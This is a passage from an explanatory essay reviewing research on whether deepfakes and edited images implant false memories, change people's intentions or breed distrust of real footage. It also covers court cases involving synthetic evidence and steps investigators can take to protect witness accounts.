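Nobody knows how long these memories would last without a correction, because the researchers thought it unethical to leave people misinformed during a pandemic. There is even less evidence on how long the effects of deepfakes last. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies published up to April 2024, all of which measured outcomes immediately and only two of which concerned memory. The study of student-made deepfakes came later and included a follow-up after a week, but by then its participants had also learned the truth.

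The chatbot that questioned people about a robbery they had witnessed still had some effect on their memories after a week, but the MIT team tested memories of its edited photographs within minutes. No one has tested whether an altered wedding picture would override people's memories of the day over a year or ten years, the timescale on which people use albums.

### Do they change what people do?

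Murphy and her colleagues avoided stories that might sway the referendum vote, so they could not measure effects on it. Their later studies asked people what they intended to do.

| Invented story | People in the study | Change in stated intentions |
|---|---|---|
| The contact-tracing app had privacy problems | 3,746 | 5% less willing to download it |
| A company was hiding a vaccine's side effects | 3,746 | No significant change |
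| Headlines for or against COVID-19 vaccines | 1,269 in the first of three experiments | No significant change |
| A scandal about Simon Harris | 443 | Up to 20% less willing to vote for Harris |
| A scandal about Mary Lou McDonald | 443 | None |
| Damaging remarks about housing by one of three party leaders | over 2,000 | 4% lower after a deepfake, 13% lower after text |

The first two rows come from *Quantifying the Effects of Fake News on Behavior*, in which each person saw a story once. The third comes from *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022). One of its invented headlines suggested that a former Pfizer employee had been in a suspicious crash just before exposing the vaccine's dangers. In its third experiment, people who saw a false anti-vaccine headline several times found it more accurate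 but were no less willing to get vaccinated.

An earlier experiment by Loomba and others, with 8,001 people, did find that participants were less willing to be vaccinated after seeing anti-vaccine stories. De Saint Laurent and colleagues point out that the participants answered before any vaccine was available, and that the researchers asked after every story whether it made them less inclined to be vaccinated. Asking this may have prompted participants to say that it did.

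The fourth and fifth rows describe the 2025 experiment by Murphy and colleagues that used the student's deepfakes. The last row comes from The Journal's *People who watched deepfakes of Irish politicians formed false memories*, which reports more than 2,000 participants, so it must be a separate experiment. Together, these results suggest that a scandal can damage one politician but not another, and that the format matters less than the story.

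In *First study to look at whether fake news actually changes people's behaviour*, written for the general public in The Conversation, Greene and Murphy acknowledge that intentions are not actions, but argue that people who don't even intend to do something are unlikely to do it. They also argue that small effects can matter, citing a fall of about 10% in childhood vaccination in the early 2000s, which followed false claims linking the MMR vaccine to autism and led to a large rise in measles.

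Even where intentions changed, the false memory may not have been the cause. People who falsely remembered the contact-tracing story were 7% less likely to say they would download the app than people who had read it without remembering it. But people were not randomly assigned to remember the story. Someone who already distrusted the app would be more likely both to remember bad news about it and to refuse to download it, just as voters remembered scandals about the other side.

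The clearest effect on real behaviour comes from a much older kind of suggestion than synthetic media. Greene and Murphy describe experiments in which researchers falsely told people that a certain food had once made them ill. Many came to believe or even remember it, and later avoided the food when offered it. Belief changed their behaviour more than memory alone did. A false picture of a person's own past could plausibly do the same, but the fabricated-news studies have found only small and uneven effects on intentions.

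### How much do the new tools add?

Sceptics can make a strong case from these results that a propagandist gains little from a fake video, because older methods already work well. The referendum study produced false memories in almost half its participants with two sentences and a genuine photograph. Barari, Lucas and Munger found in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* that deepfakes were about as credible as false text or audio. Most laboratory studies also test memory for trivial things, such as the colour of a stranger's hair, and people may more carefully defend memories that matter to them. Ching and colleagues place the fear of deepfakes in a long line of alarms about new technology, including an early fear that the telephone would end privacy.

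The referendum study weakens the point about trivial events, because its participants cared enough about the subject to vote on it a few days later. But they had not witnessed the events, so the study provides little evidence about how firmly people remember important things they saw.

People alarmed by deepfakes can accept that one deepfake misleads no more than one paragraph of text and still expect more harm in total, because software can produce any number of false pictures and repeating a false detail usually makes people more likely to accept it. Software can also tailor a story to its reader. In the referendum study, the poster story gained 10 to 16 percentage points when it attacked the side the reader opposed, and a campaign that knew how someone planned to vote could always choose that version. The effect of such targeting is an inference, since every participant read the same few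 stories.

Quality may also matter. In PsyPost's figures for the 2025 experiment, false memories rose from 6% with text to 14% with audio or video, and to 25% with a video from a paid service. But overall the deepfakes had no consistent advantage, and the larger Irish experiment found almost no difference between video and text. The 25% figure may come from one story or group, but it is a reason to repeat the comparison with current tools.

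The case for concern is strongest for personal pictures. In 2002, Kimberley Wade's team needed a relative's help and a skilled editor to make a fake photograph of a student in a hot-air balloon. Anyone with an old family photograph can now animate it in a few minutes, and the person in it may watch the result for years and trust whoever sent it. The sceptics' evidence about politicians and film remakes doesn't apply to this situation, and little of the evidence on the other side does either.

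### Distrust of genuine footage

Synthetic media can also lead people to doubt what is real. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) split 100 people into two groups. One watched clearly labelled AI-generated videos, and the other watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched videos made by people. Those who had started with AI videos doubted the later ones more and were less confident in their judgments, even though no one had deceived them.

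Other studies suggest the same. In *Synthetic Realities*, viewers judged only 64% of authentic clips correctly, and many called real footage AI-made. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 40 people in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* and concluded that knowing a video might be AI-generated can make people search it for flaws instead of watching it normally. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, just mentioning that deepfakes exist lowered the guilt rating for the real confession from 2.18 to 1.49.

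Participants in such studies know that some clips may be fake, so they are probably more suspicious than people scrolling through a feed. But people also mistake real footage for fake outside the laboratory. Ching and colleagues cite research by Twomey and others on Twitter posts about the war in Ukraine, in which the most common deepfake-related misinformation was the claim that real footage was fake.

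Genuine photographs and video can correct a witness's mistaken memory, as body-camera footage partly did for readers of a faulty police report. A witness who dismisses real footage as AI-made keeps the mistake. People could also come to doubt an accurate memory because the picture that confirms it looks too perfect. None of these experiments tested either possibility.

### Witnesses and courts

Courts have already dealt with synthetic evidence, though the best-known disputes are about whether to admit or believe a recording. In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), the defence in a triple-murder case wanted to show jurors a phone video sharpened with AI software. The judge refused, partly because the tool's method was opaque and the video would cause "a muddling of eyewitness testimony". In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California judge concluded that the plaintiffs had submitted a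 deepfake video of a supposed witness and dismissed their case.

The opposite problem is that people can dismiss real recordings as fake. In *Huang v. Tesla* in 2023, the family of a driver who died in a crash relied on recorded statements by Elon Musk about the car's self-driving features. Tesla's lawyers replied that the recordings might be deepfakes, since Musk was a frequent target. The judge called the argument deeply troubling because it would let any famous person disown what they had said in public. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend".

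None of these cases depended on a witness whose memory a synthetic image had changed. *AI-generated media and the erosion of trust in legal settings* (2025), a review of legal cases and the psychology of false confessions, reports that no research has directly tested whether generative AI can distort memory and lead people to confess falsely. The nearest evidence comes from an old study, Nash and Wade's quiz experiment, in which most of the students who watched a doctored clip of themselves accepted that they had taken the money. An investigator who confronted a suspect with a generated video would be repeating that procedure with far higher stakes.

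A court will often accept a photograph once a witness testifies that it fairly shows the scene, so the witness's memory is the check on the picture. If the witness has already seen an edited version, that version may have shaped the memory, and the check is no longer independent. *Deep distortions in faces and places* reports experiments in which people remembered the same image as showing several incompatible people or places, and the researchers expect similar errors when witnesses authenticate photographs of locations.

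An investigator can take several steps to protect a witness's account without knowing whether any picture is false. The most useful is to record the account before showing the witness any image, because the recording will stay the same even if the witness's memory changes. The investigator can then ask which pictures, videos and AI summaries of the event the witness has already seen, and obtain the original files. However, recalling an event in an early interview can make people more susceptible to misinformation they encounter later, so the witness also needs a warning about pictures that may circulate afterwards.

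Recording witnesses' accounts early also helps when several of them agree. Witnesses who have watched the same clip may agree only because of it, and their accounts from before they saw it can show whether they already agreed.
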